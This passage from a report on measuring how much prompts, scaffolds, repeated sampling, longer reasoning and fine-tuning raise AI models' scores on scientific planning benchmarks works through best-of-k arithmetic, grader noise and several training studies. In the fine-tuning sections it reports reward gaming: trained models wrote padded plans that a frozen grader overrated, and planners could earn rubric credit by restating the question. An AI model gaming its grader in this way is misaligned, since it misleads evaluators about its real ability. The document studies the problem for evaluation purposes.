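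The researchers first gave the models separate question sets on the knowledge and reasoning that each kind of work needs, and estimated the models' abilities from the answers. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts an agent's success from those abilities, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions are. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' failures and that developers will have to train the models differently.

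The 1.5% doesn't show that scaffolds have small effects, because a share of variance depends on how much everything else varies. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% in one scaffold, and each scores 10 points higher in another. The variance between the models is 600 and the variance between the scaffolds is 5², or 25, so

scaffold's share = 25 ÷ (25 + 600) = 4%

If the three models instead score 48%, 50% and 52%, and again gain 10 points each, the variance between the models is only 2.7 and the scaffold's share is 90%. The elicitation gap is still 10 points. Corral compares a 2024 model with a much stronger one from late 2025, so the scaffolds' share would tend to be small even if they added a useful number of points.

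The two scaffolds were also very similar. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls as one stream of text, while in the other scaffold it uses the tool-calling format built into its interface. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test workflows with separate planning stages, better memory or several cooperating agents, so the test included no workflow like OptED. They acknowledge that their scores reflect what minimal scaffolds can do.

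Even these two scaffolds made a large difference to one model. The following figures are simple averages over the 17 combinations of environment and difficulty in the Corral results:

| Model | ReAct | Built-in tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B moves from last place to second. On the easiest synthesis-planning tasks, it scored 5% with ReAct and 78% with tool calling, and in building models of catalyst surfaces it went from 0% to 100%. The likely cause is formatting, since 41% of its runs contained malformed output that the researchers didn't try to repair. Under METR's classification, these are spurious failures, and someone who saw only the ReAct scores would badly underestimate the model. The 1.5% figure doesn't reflect this because the statistical model assumes each scaffold has the same effect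 on all three models.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a more extreme kind of help. They collected successful and failed runs of each task, replayed part of one to an agent as though the agent had done that work itself, and let it carry on from there. In the more routine tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, the agent beat its ordinary score after just one or two successful steps. In synthesis planning, ion identification and working out molecular structures from spectra, it improved only when it received all but the last one or two steps.

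This is good evidence that a better start isn't enough for the harder tasks, but weaker evidence against better scaffolds in general. The first step in identifying an ion may be a flame test, and an agent given the result still has to choose the next test and interpret any contradictions. After the replayed steps, the agent continued in the same simple scaffold. The experiment didn't try a workflow that would help throughout the run, such as one that required the agent to list the remaining candidates after every test. When the replay leaves only one step, it already contains most of the answer.

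The researchers' evidence about how agents reason has a similar limit. They found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They say these habits persist across scaffolds, but this analysis covered only ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning. When experts labelled a separate set of runs from both scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated a plan 240 times in ReAct and 34 times with tool calling, so the scaffold seemed to change some of the model's habits.

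### Better habits without better scores

Scaffolds can change a model's behaviour a lot without improving its results much. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a small model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, the agent could propose a selection method, train the small model on the selected data and see the small model's average score on eight benchmarks. Training on a random selection gives a score of 31.9, and training on the full pool gives 37.1.

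The agent worked under five sets of instructions. One offered an optional list of possible strategies, and another offered optional summaries of research papers. A third required the agent to cite concrete evidence and state a hypothesis before each change, and a fourth required it to adapt a published method in every round.

| Instructions | Average score | Best session | Rounds that tried a new type of method | Rounds with only a shallow change |
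|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Evidence before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Adapt a published method | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

Without a compulsory scaffold, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of data from different sources, even when it had the list of strategies. This suggests that it wasn't short of ideas. Both compulsory scaffolds made shallow changes rare. But when the agent had to cite evidence, its best selection was still an adjustment of the proportions, and its average score was 0.8 points lower than with the task description only. When it had to adapt published methods, it tried new types of method much more often, but the average rose by only 0.3 points. One session scored 34.9, higher than two published selection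 methods that scored 34.5 and 34.1 with ten times as many examples.

Kang and colleagues ran only three sessions under each set of instructions, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The sessions that adapted published methods also varied more than the others, so a high best score was more likely even if the average was the same. Some of the change in behaviour comes directly from the instructions, since an agent that has to cite evidence in every round will cite more evidence. An evaluator therefore can't take better-looking transcripts as proof that a scaffold has raised a model's performance.

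METR found a similarly modest effect in March 2024, when it tested versions of GPT-4 on agent tasks ranging from fixing servers to answering science questions. It added more tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. OpenAI's training after the initial text-prediction stage had already raised the rate from 5% to 30%. With the same model, two popular agent programs of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

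Only the last 8 points count as an elicitation gap here, because the earlier rise came from building the model. METR spent just a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, so the 5% may be too low. A team that started from a popular agent program could have reported a larger gain by fixing the program's faults.

### Do gaps shrink as models improve?

Clearer instructions seem to help stronger models less. Among the five OpenAI models on Idea2Plan, the combined gain from fuller instructions and a worked example fell from 8.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 1.2 for GPT-5, with the three models in between gaining 5.9, 4.5 and 2.8. The gain also shrank as a share of the points still available, from 9% for GPT-4.1 to 3% for GPT-5, so stronger models having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the drop. The three non-OpenAI models fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, started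 at 36.7% and gained only 1.1 points.

Explicit advice on how to think may also help less as models get stronger. OptED's rules and checklists raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 0.70 points but raised the stronger GPT-5.2's by only 0.16. Mo and colleagues tried a scaffold that makes the model run a thought experiment on its draft hypothesis and then revise it. A small Qwen model gained 0.61 points, a larger one 0.36, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models roughly nothing. In sample transcripts, the stronger models already made similar checks without being told to. This evidence is thin, though, because the scaffold's average gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, and picking the best of three ordinary attempts worked at least as well.

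Search, by contrast, helps strong models more than weak ones. Mo and colleagues ranked their 28 models by their scores with fixed papers. When the models had to search instead, the weakest quarter lost 0.18 points and the strongest quarter gained 0.76. Weak models may waste their searches or just restate what they find, while strong models may turn it into a more workable idea. A test without search would therefore underestimate strong models more than weak ones.

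That trend may not continue indefinitely. The four models with the highest scores on fixed papers, three of them Gemini models from outside the main comparison, gained between 0.35 and 0.70 points. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 started lower and gained 1.21 and 1.08 points. GPT-5 also departed from the trend, scoring slightly lower with the Idea2Plan agent, but the agent's search tool returned summaries written by a weaker model, which may have limited what GPT-5 could learn.

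All of these comparisons use models that have since been surpassed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, among the newest in Mo and colleagues' study, is older than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came last on BenchBench-Protocol. The LabBench hints show that a late-2026 model's performance can still depend heavily on wording, but they don't show how much general instructions would help. An evaluator could measure this by using development tasks to write the instructions, then running GPT-6 Astra on new tasks with and without them.

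## Sampling many plans and allowing longer reasoning

An evaluator can also keep the prompt and scaffold unchanged and request ten plans for the same task. Language models generate text partly at random, so the plans will differ and some will be better than others. Or the evaluator can request one plan and let the model reason for longer before it answers. Both methods use more computation but require no knowledge of laboratory work, so they are easy to add to an existing test.

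### Calculating best-of-k

Best-of-k is the expected highest score among k attempts at a task. An evaluator can estimate it by grading n plans, where n is larger than k, and averaging the highest scores from every possible group of k plans. This is better than grading only k plans and keeping the highest score, because that result depends heavily on luck.

To do this, the evaluator sorts the attempts from the lowest score to the highest. Attempt i is the best of a group if the group contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 attempts ranked below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

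probability that attempt i is the best = C(i − 1, k − 1) ÷ C(n, k)

Multiplying each attempt's score by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected best-of-k.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the coverslip task and scores 40%, 50%, 55%, 65% and 80%, an average of 58%. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. The 80% plan is the best in the four pairs that include it, the 65% plan in three, the 55% plan in two and the 50% plan in one, so

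best-of-2 = 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.1 × 50 = 67.5%

The same calculation gives 73% for three attempts, 77% for four and 80% for five. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. When k equals n, only one group is possible and the result is the highest score, so an evaluator who wants a stable estimate of best-of-ten should make more than ten attempts per task. On a full benchmark, the evaluator calculates best-of-k for each task and then averages across tasks.

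### Ten attempts on BenchBench-Protocol

Sivakumar and colleagues estimated the same quantity by repeatedly drawing k of each model's ten attempts at random. The last column below gives the gain from one attempt to ten as a share of the headroom.

| Model | One attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 39.5% |
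| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 52.8% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.6% | 57.7% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 52.7% | 19.6% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 23.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 43.5% | 50.3% | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 39.4% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 20.3% |

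Claude Opus 5 gains 16.1 points from ten attempts, and more than a third of that comes from the second attempt. Kimi K3 is slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt, passes it with two and leads by 5.3 points with ten. Sivakumar and colleagues found that Sol's answers were more consistent and kept more closely to the exact constraints of the protocol, while some of Kimi K3's were weaker and others more complete. Best-of-k counts only the best answer, so it favours a model whose answers vary a lot.

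It also hides broken answers, which account for about 5 of the 18.1 points GLM 5.2 gained. Measured from its corrected single-attempt score, GLM 5.2 gained 12.9 points, or 22% of the headroom, about as much as the GPT-5.6 models. Kimi K3 had fewer broken answers and still gained 15.1 points after the same correction.

### Why best-of-ten is an upper bound

Sivakumar and colleagues used the rubric to pick the best of ten plans. They call this oracle selection and describe the result as an upper bound. A scientist with ten plans for staining cells in a 96-well plate has no rubric, and if they pick a plan at random, their expected score is the same as for a single attempt. With Claude Opus 5, a scientist who chooses fairly well would score between 59.2% (a single attempt) and 75.3% (oracle selection). Someone with a bad rule, such as always taking the longest plan, could score below 59.2%.

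A simple way to describe a person's or model's skill at choosing is

share of the gain kept = (average score of chosen plans − average score of all plans) ÷ (best-of-k − average score of all plans)

If the chosen plans from Claude Opus 5 averaged 65%, the chooser would have kept 5.8 of the 16.1 points, or 36%.

The upper bound is achievable in some kinds of planning. BenchBench-Cloning runs each protocol in a simulator, and a laboratory with similar software could simulate ten protocols overnight and keep one that produces the right plasmid. Most laboratory work has no such simulator.

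The bound applies only to choosing one plan. In the coverslip example, a plan that adjusts the volumes and the washing might score 80%, while one that adjusts the volumes and checks the microscope might score 70%. If a scientist merged them, the combined plan would score 100%.

### Grading errors in the best score

Taking the highest score also favors plans that the grader overrated. Suppose ten plans are equally good but the grader's scores for them vary at random, with a standard deviation of s points. The highest-scoring plan will appear, on average, about 1.54s points better than it is, as with the ten equally good prompts in the example of selection error.

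To get a rough idea of s, imagine a rubric with ten criteria of equal weight, and a grader that marks one criterion in ten a level too high or too low. Each mistake is worth half the credit for that criterion, so

s = √(0.1 × 50² ÷ 10) = 5 points

and the best of ten equally good plans would appear 7.7 points better than the rest.

Real plans do differ in quality, so noise explains only part of a measured gain. If quality and grading errors both follow a normal distribution,

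real gain = measured gain × (variance in quality ÷ variance in scores)

For Claude Opus 5, a gain of 16.1 points implies that its scores on a typical task have a standard deviation of 16.1 ÷ 1.54, or about 10.5 points. If the noise had a standard deviation (s) of 5 points, it would account for 23% of the variance, and the real gain would be about 12.4 points.

The remedy is to choose the best plan with one grading and report its score from another. In the example with five attempts, suppose a second grading gives the same plans, in the same order, 44%, 50%, 58%, 66% and 70%. The evaluator keeps the order from the first grading but uses the new scores in the formula. Best-of-2 falls from 67.5% to 64.4%, and best-of-5 from 80% to 70%, although the average score barely changes. This doubles the amount of grading but requires no new plans.

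Running the same grader twice removes only its random errors, so the second grading should come from a model from a different family or, for a sample of tasks, from experts.

### Can models choose their own best plan?

If a model could recognise its best plan, users could get some of the best-of-k gain without a rubric. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is about research proposals rather than protocols.

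*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, a researcher who felt strongly confident about both proposals had scored them at least two points apart.

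Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance, and no other model clearly beat it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

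The result may be even worse for choices among plans for the same task, which best-of-k requires. Only 18 of the TASTE pairs were proposals written for the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right.

The models seem to have judged these pairs mainly by how well each proposal answered the question, although they were told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. This mistake might do less harm with laboratory protocols, because a protocol that answers the scientist's request more fully is usually better.

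There are other reasons to think that choosing among protocols could be easier. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals in several rounds, which probably removed many of the weak ones that a model could spot. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also argued that the test gave both the researchers and Fable 5 too few resources to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

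Models may also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias wouldn't affect a choice among ten plans by the same model, but it would matter if a scientist's plan were among the candidates.

To test selection directly, an evaluator could show a model its own ten BenchBench-Protocol answers without the rubric, ask it to pick one, and then grade that answer as usual. The evaluator should repeat this with the answers in a different order, because swapping the two proposals in a TASTE pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

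Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of machine-learning experiments for a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the expert baseline's score with less than half of the experimental computation, though the confidence interval for this reduction is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The baseline was itself a best-of-k score, because Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best attempt on each. Most laboratory plans can't be improved this quickly, because one round of an experiment may take days.

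### Voting

For questions with short answers, a majority vote is another way to choose an answer without a rubric. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,125 such questions based on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They found that GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often made the same mistakes. Of 22 questions about synthesising porous materials called MOFs, all four models got the same four wrong, so neither a vote nor a perfect method of choosing among their answers could have corrected those.

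The models' results on another topic, the properties of metal compounds, show how much scores can differ between picking the best answer and relying on agreement. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, on 40% of these questions none of the four models was right, on 30% one was, on 20% two were, and on 10% three were, so the models averaged 25%. Using the answer key to pick the best of the four answers would score 60%, while accepting only an answer shared by at least three models would score 10%.

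Whole plans vary too much for a simple vote, but a vote may work for individual decisions. If eight of ten coverslip plans recommend a glass-bottomed plate, that is some evidence for using one. This evidence is weaker than agreement among eight scientists, because the plans come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

### When every attempt has to work

Best-of-k describes a user who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. Other users need to know how often all k attempts succeed. If a model passes a task in c of n attempts, then for a random group of k

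chance that at least one passes = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

chance that all pass = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If a model passes 7 of 10 attempts, three of those attempts picked at random have a 99% chance of including at least one pass, but a 29% chance of all being passes.

A laboratory that sends plans straight to a robot should care about the second number, since nobody will catch a bad plan before it ruins the samples. A safety evaluator usually cares more about the first, because a determined person can keep trying. In that case, k should be the number of plans the person could realistically check, which may be far smaller than the number they could generate. For someone with a thousand plans but only enough materials to test three, best-of-3 is a closer measure, unless they can tell the plans apart some other way.

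For graded plans, the equivalent of "all pass" is the worst score among k attempts. With two attempts, it takes no new data, because the better and the worse score always add up to twice their average:

worst-of-2 = 2 × (average score) − best-of-2

On the worse of two attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 43.3% and Kimi K3 scores 38.6%, a lead of 4.7 points for Sol. Kimi K3 leads by 1.9 points on the better attempt. Some of Kimi K3's low scores come from misformatted answers, but those also count as failures if an unsupervised robot has to use the answers.

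Developers sometimes report this kind of consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for a test on spreadsheets and reports, in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average for a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Converting one kind of score into the other requires the results for each question.

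### What longer reasoning adds

Sivakumar and colleagues ran every model on BenchBench-Protocol at its highest reasoning setting, so the reported scores already include the gain from longer reasoning. Many other benchmarks use a default or lower setting, and it would help to know how much that affects their scores.

Song and colleagues found large gains from reasoning before answering. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1 in most areas, and accuracy rose from 65% to 100% on one rule of thumb for whether a drug can be taken by mouth. The two models share a base but differ in later training, so the difference between them isn't an elicitation gap in the strict sense.

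Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from medium to high, with the model held fixed, changed its accuracy from 70% to 69% in biology, 53% to 60% in chemistry, 74% to 75% in materials science and 58% to 60% in physics. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of diminishing returns, since most such gains were within the margin of error. The 7-point gain in chemistry would be useful if it held up.

Much greater effort helped with the hardest questions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5-pro scored 22.4% on a set of 86 such questions, while every standard model scored below 12%. It answered nine questions that all the other models missed, but cost twelve times as much. If Song and colleagues picked these questions because the standard models had failed them, the comparison is somewhat unfair to those models.

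Newer measurements are mixed, and most cover tasks closer to planning. On BenchBench-Cloning, GPT-6 Astra kept improving up to its highest reasoning setting, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. On TASTE, Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum. It also gained 12 points when it had to score proposals one at a time, and it was the only model to improve with more reasoning in both formats.

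The newsletter Import AI describes a test in which an agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets the result of one heating experiment, designs four more and can use a simulator, which may be wrong, for example because it leaves out a glued joint in the real sample. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. An evaluator who tested those models only at the default would have concluded that they couldn't do the task.

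Models don't always do more work when they are allowed to. When Mo and colleagues allowed five models up to 20 calls to a literature search tool, the models used only 21% to 38% of them. None of the five improved significantly when the limit rose from five calls to ten, and only a small Qwen model gained from the increase to 20. An evaluator who reports that a higher limit made no difference should also report how much of it the model used.

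Longer working times don't mean better results either. Inc. Russia reports on a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra did best with a median working time of 1.3 hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly. The test compares different models, so it can't show whether either would have done better with more or less time. GPT-6 Astra also judged the work, which may have helped its ranking.

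More attempts and longer reasoning both use the evaluation budget, so an evaluator should compare them at equal cost. Suppose a model passes 20% of cloning tasks at a low reasoning setting and 30% at a high one that costs four times as much. The evaluator could instead make four low-setting attempts at each task. If every task were equally hard, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of the four passed. If the model always passed the same fifth of the tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would stay at 20%. Four quick attempts could be far better than one slow one if a simulator can identify the passing protocol. Without some way to check the plans, the slow attempt is probably safer.

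## Training the model further

Further training, usually called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it writes. Its effect therefore lasts from one request to the next, whereas a better prompt or scaffold leaves the model unchanged.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a request and a finished answer, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that answer. For the coverslip task, the answer could be a scientist's adaptation of the protocol. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write an ideal plan, but the scores have to be reasonably reliable.

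Training is probably the strongest form of elicitation. A prompt can hold only a limited number of instructions and examples, while training can draw on thousands of examples and affect every answer the model gives. In METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4, for example, OpenAI's later training helped about three times as much as METR's tools and prompts.

Results from further training are also the hardest to interpret. An evaluator can read a prompt and see what help it contains, but thousands of training examples may contain a lot of scientific knowledge that the model lacked. With enough examples, almost any model could become a good planner, and the "elicitation gap" would mostly reflect what the training data taught it.

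### Rewards taken from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write better research plans. The training required thousands of research goals with rubrics, which experts would have taken too long to write, so the team had language models extract both from published papers.

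For each paper, one model generated up to three research goals, each with 15 rubric items and a summary of how the paper had solved the problem. A second model cut each goal's rubric to 10 items and kept the best goal. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers. The team built similar sets from medical papers and from recent preprints in eight subjects, including physics and economics.

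During training, the model wrote eight plans for each goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the original model, meaning that its weights stayed the same throughout. A model can usefully grade its own work here because the grader sees the rubric and the summary of the paper's solution, while the planner sees only the goal. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was

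reward = (satisfied items ÷ all items) − penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or lacked the required format, and 0 otherwise. In early trials without a word limit, plans grew much longer, since longer plans tend to score higher. The limit did not apply to the model's reasoning before it wrote the plan.

The training then compared the eight plans. If most satisfied three items and one satisfied five, it adjusted the weights to make the plan with five more likely. If all eight scored the same, the model learned nothing from that goal.

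After about 120 rounds of training, the scores given by the frozen copy used as the training grader kept rising, but those given by a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to fall behind. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the frozen copy to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from round 100 for their main machine-learning results. An evaluator who measured the gain with the frozen copy would have overestimated it.

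### What the experts thought

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three of the experts assessed each goal, spending 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in all. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the original model's.

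The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on how clear the plans were to carry out and 36.4% on feasibility. A laboratory short of time or money might reasonably prefer the original model's simpler plans.

The experts also judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of rubric items, up from 73.8%. This gain of 6.0 points is 23% of the largest gain possible. Three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, graded plans for a larger set of goals, and the average score they gave the machine-learning plans rose from 25.6% to 31.4%.

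The reported relative gains of 12% to 22% come from these model graders, and they make the improvement sound larger than it is. The 22% gain is a rise of 5.8 points, from 25.6% to 31.4%, which is large in relative terms because the starting score was low. The experts found a rise of about the same number of points, but they marked more leniently, so their starting score was higher and the relative gain was only 8%.

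### Gains in other fields

Goel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each set of papers and tested the copies on the other sets as well. The following scores are averages over the three model graders:

| Training papers | Machine-learning goals | Medical goals | Preprint goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.6% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| Machine learning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 31.2% |
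| Medical | 29.8% | 45.0% | 32.1% |
| Preprints | not clear | 40.9% | 30.6% |

One cell is blank because the paper gives identical figures for the preprint-trained model on two of the tests, which is probably a copying error.

Training on medical papers raised the score on machine-learning goals by 4.2 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on machine-learning papers. It also raised scores on the preprint goals more than training on preprints did, perhaps because preprints haven't been through peer review. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, with training on machine-learning papers adding 1.6 points on medical goals, compared with 5.4 from training on medical papers.

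The evidence outside machine learning is weaker, because no human experts checked those plans. When the three model graders had to choose between the original and trained models' plans instead of applying the rubric, their choices differed sharply. On medical goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plan 69% of the time, GPT-5 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet 28.5%. On preprint goals, the three averaged exactly 50%. Claude's choices may deserve less weight, since they matched the experts' majority choice on only half of the machine-learning goals, while the other two graders matched it on about three quarters. Still, the plans seem to have improved more on the rubrics than in the graders' overall judgment.

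### PaperGym and Thoth

A rubric can also reward a model for repeating the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether it could infer each rubric item from the research goal alone. It could infer 31% of the items in Meta's machine-learning set and 34% of those in the preprint set. If a goal asks for a fully automated method and the rubric checks that the method is automated, a planner can earn some credit by restating the request.

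This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because following the scientist's constraints is part of good planning, and the Meta grader also required each answer to be specific and well justified. But a gain on such items may come from closer attention to the prompt rather than better scientific judgment. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by writing each question from a paper's goal and background and basing the criteria on its methods and experiments. Only 3.7% of their training criteria could be inferred from the question.

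They also trained in two stages. The first, called self-distillation, uses two copies of the model, only one of which is given the rubric. The copy without the rubric writes a plan, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the copy with the rubric. In effect, the model learns to write as if it had the rubric. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of the model as grader, much as in the Meta study. The smallest model graded poorly, so a larger one graded its plans.

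The scores below are averages over five tests of research planning and scientific question answering:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Both stages | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

The two-stage gains of 4.8 to 5.6 points are close to Meta's, although the tests differ. On Meta's own machine-learning goals, the largest of these models gained 3.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded all five tests and had also written the PaperGym training criteria, so confirmation from experts or another grader would be useful. Wang and colleagues point out that their trained 8B model beats the far larger Kimi K2.6 on one of the tests, but the 8B model's average is 13 points below Kimi's.

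Thoth, a model for writing laboratory protocols, seems to have gained much more. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it from Qwen3-8B using about 12,000 biological protocols. They trained it first on protocol texts, then with supervised fine-tuning, and finally with reinforcement learning. Its average score rose from 34.3% to 52.1%, and a smaller version's score rose from 29.1% to 51.1%.

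These scores measure how closely the model's protocol matches a single reference protocol, which is narrower than the quality of a plan. A program computed the reward, without a model grader or rubric, by comparing the two protocols on the number of steps, the order of the actions, and the materials and conditions in each step. Several of the nine scores in the average use the same comparisons as the reward. One of them is the share of protocols with exactly as many steps as the reference, which rose from 24% to 53%.

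In the coverslip example, a scientist could write two washes as one step or two, with no difference to the cells. A model can raise its score on this test by learning how the reference protocols divide up their steps. GPT-5 averaged 32.8%, less than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which also suggests that the test penalises unfamiliar ways of writing a protocol. Thoth's 18-point gain is therefore not evidence that training works three times as well on laboratory protocols as on research plans.

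### When training makes plans worse

Huang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on Idea2Plan, their test of how well models turn research ideas into plans. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans from papers at the previous year's conference. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.8% to 31.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 42.8% to 30.6%. They report that the trained models invented more facts, especially in their literature reviews.

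The section scores suggest another cause for most of GPT-4.1's loss:

| Section of the plan | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Key literature | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| Methods | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Experiments | 31.7% | 27.9% |
| Resources and ethics | 65.1% | 21.9% |

GPT-4.1's score for the section on resources and ethics fell by 43.2 points. That section makes up a fifth of the total, so it accounts for 8.6 of the 9.2 points lost overall. Without it, GPT-4.1's score barely changed, from 34.8% to 34.1%, and its methods improved. GPT-4.1-mini also lost 3.7 points outside that section, so its decline was more general.

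GPT-4.1 probably learned from the training plans to write less, rather than forgetting what to write about resources and ethics. Training can therefore create an elicitation gap as well as close one. A failed training run can't lower the measured gap, but an evaluator who tried only supervised fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 couldn't do any better.

Supervised fine-tuning also did badly in the other studies of research plans. Wang and colleagues found small gains for two models and a loss for the largest. Goel and colleagues tried it on the small Qwen3-4B, whose score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, although the plans it was trained to imitate scored 24.1%. It picked up their style, down to the same first word, but stopped following explicit requirements in the goal. With reinforcement learning, the same model reached 29.7%, higher than the plans used for fine-tuning.

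A likely reason is that a research goal has many good plans and each training example shows only one. Training the model to copy an example rewards matching its wording as much as its substance. If the example cites a paper the model has no information about, the model may learn to produce plausible citations whether or not it has information about the papers. With reinforcement learning, the model can keep its own approach and change only what affects the score.

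### Did training reveal an ability or teach one?

Goel and colleagues write that their training may be viewed as eliciting planning abilities the model already had, and that teaching new ones may require better learning methods. Wang and colleagues instead describe the model as absorbing new knowledge during self-distillation. They base this partly on the model's word choices becoming more varied, but that could also happen if training brought out options the model already had.

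If training revealed an ability the model already had, the benchmark had understated the original model, but if training taught the ability, the original score was about right. A safety evaluator may care less about this difference, because a person who wants help with something dangerous benefits either way. The cost of the training matters more to that evaluator, and it can be low for small models. Wang and colleagues trained each of their models on four GPUs.

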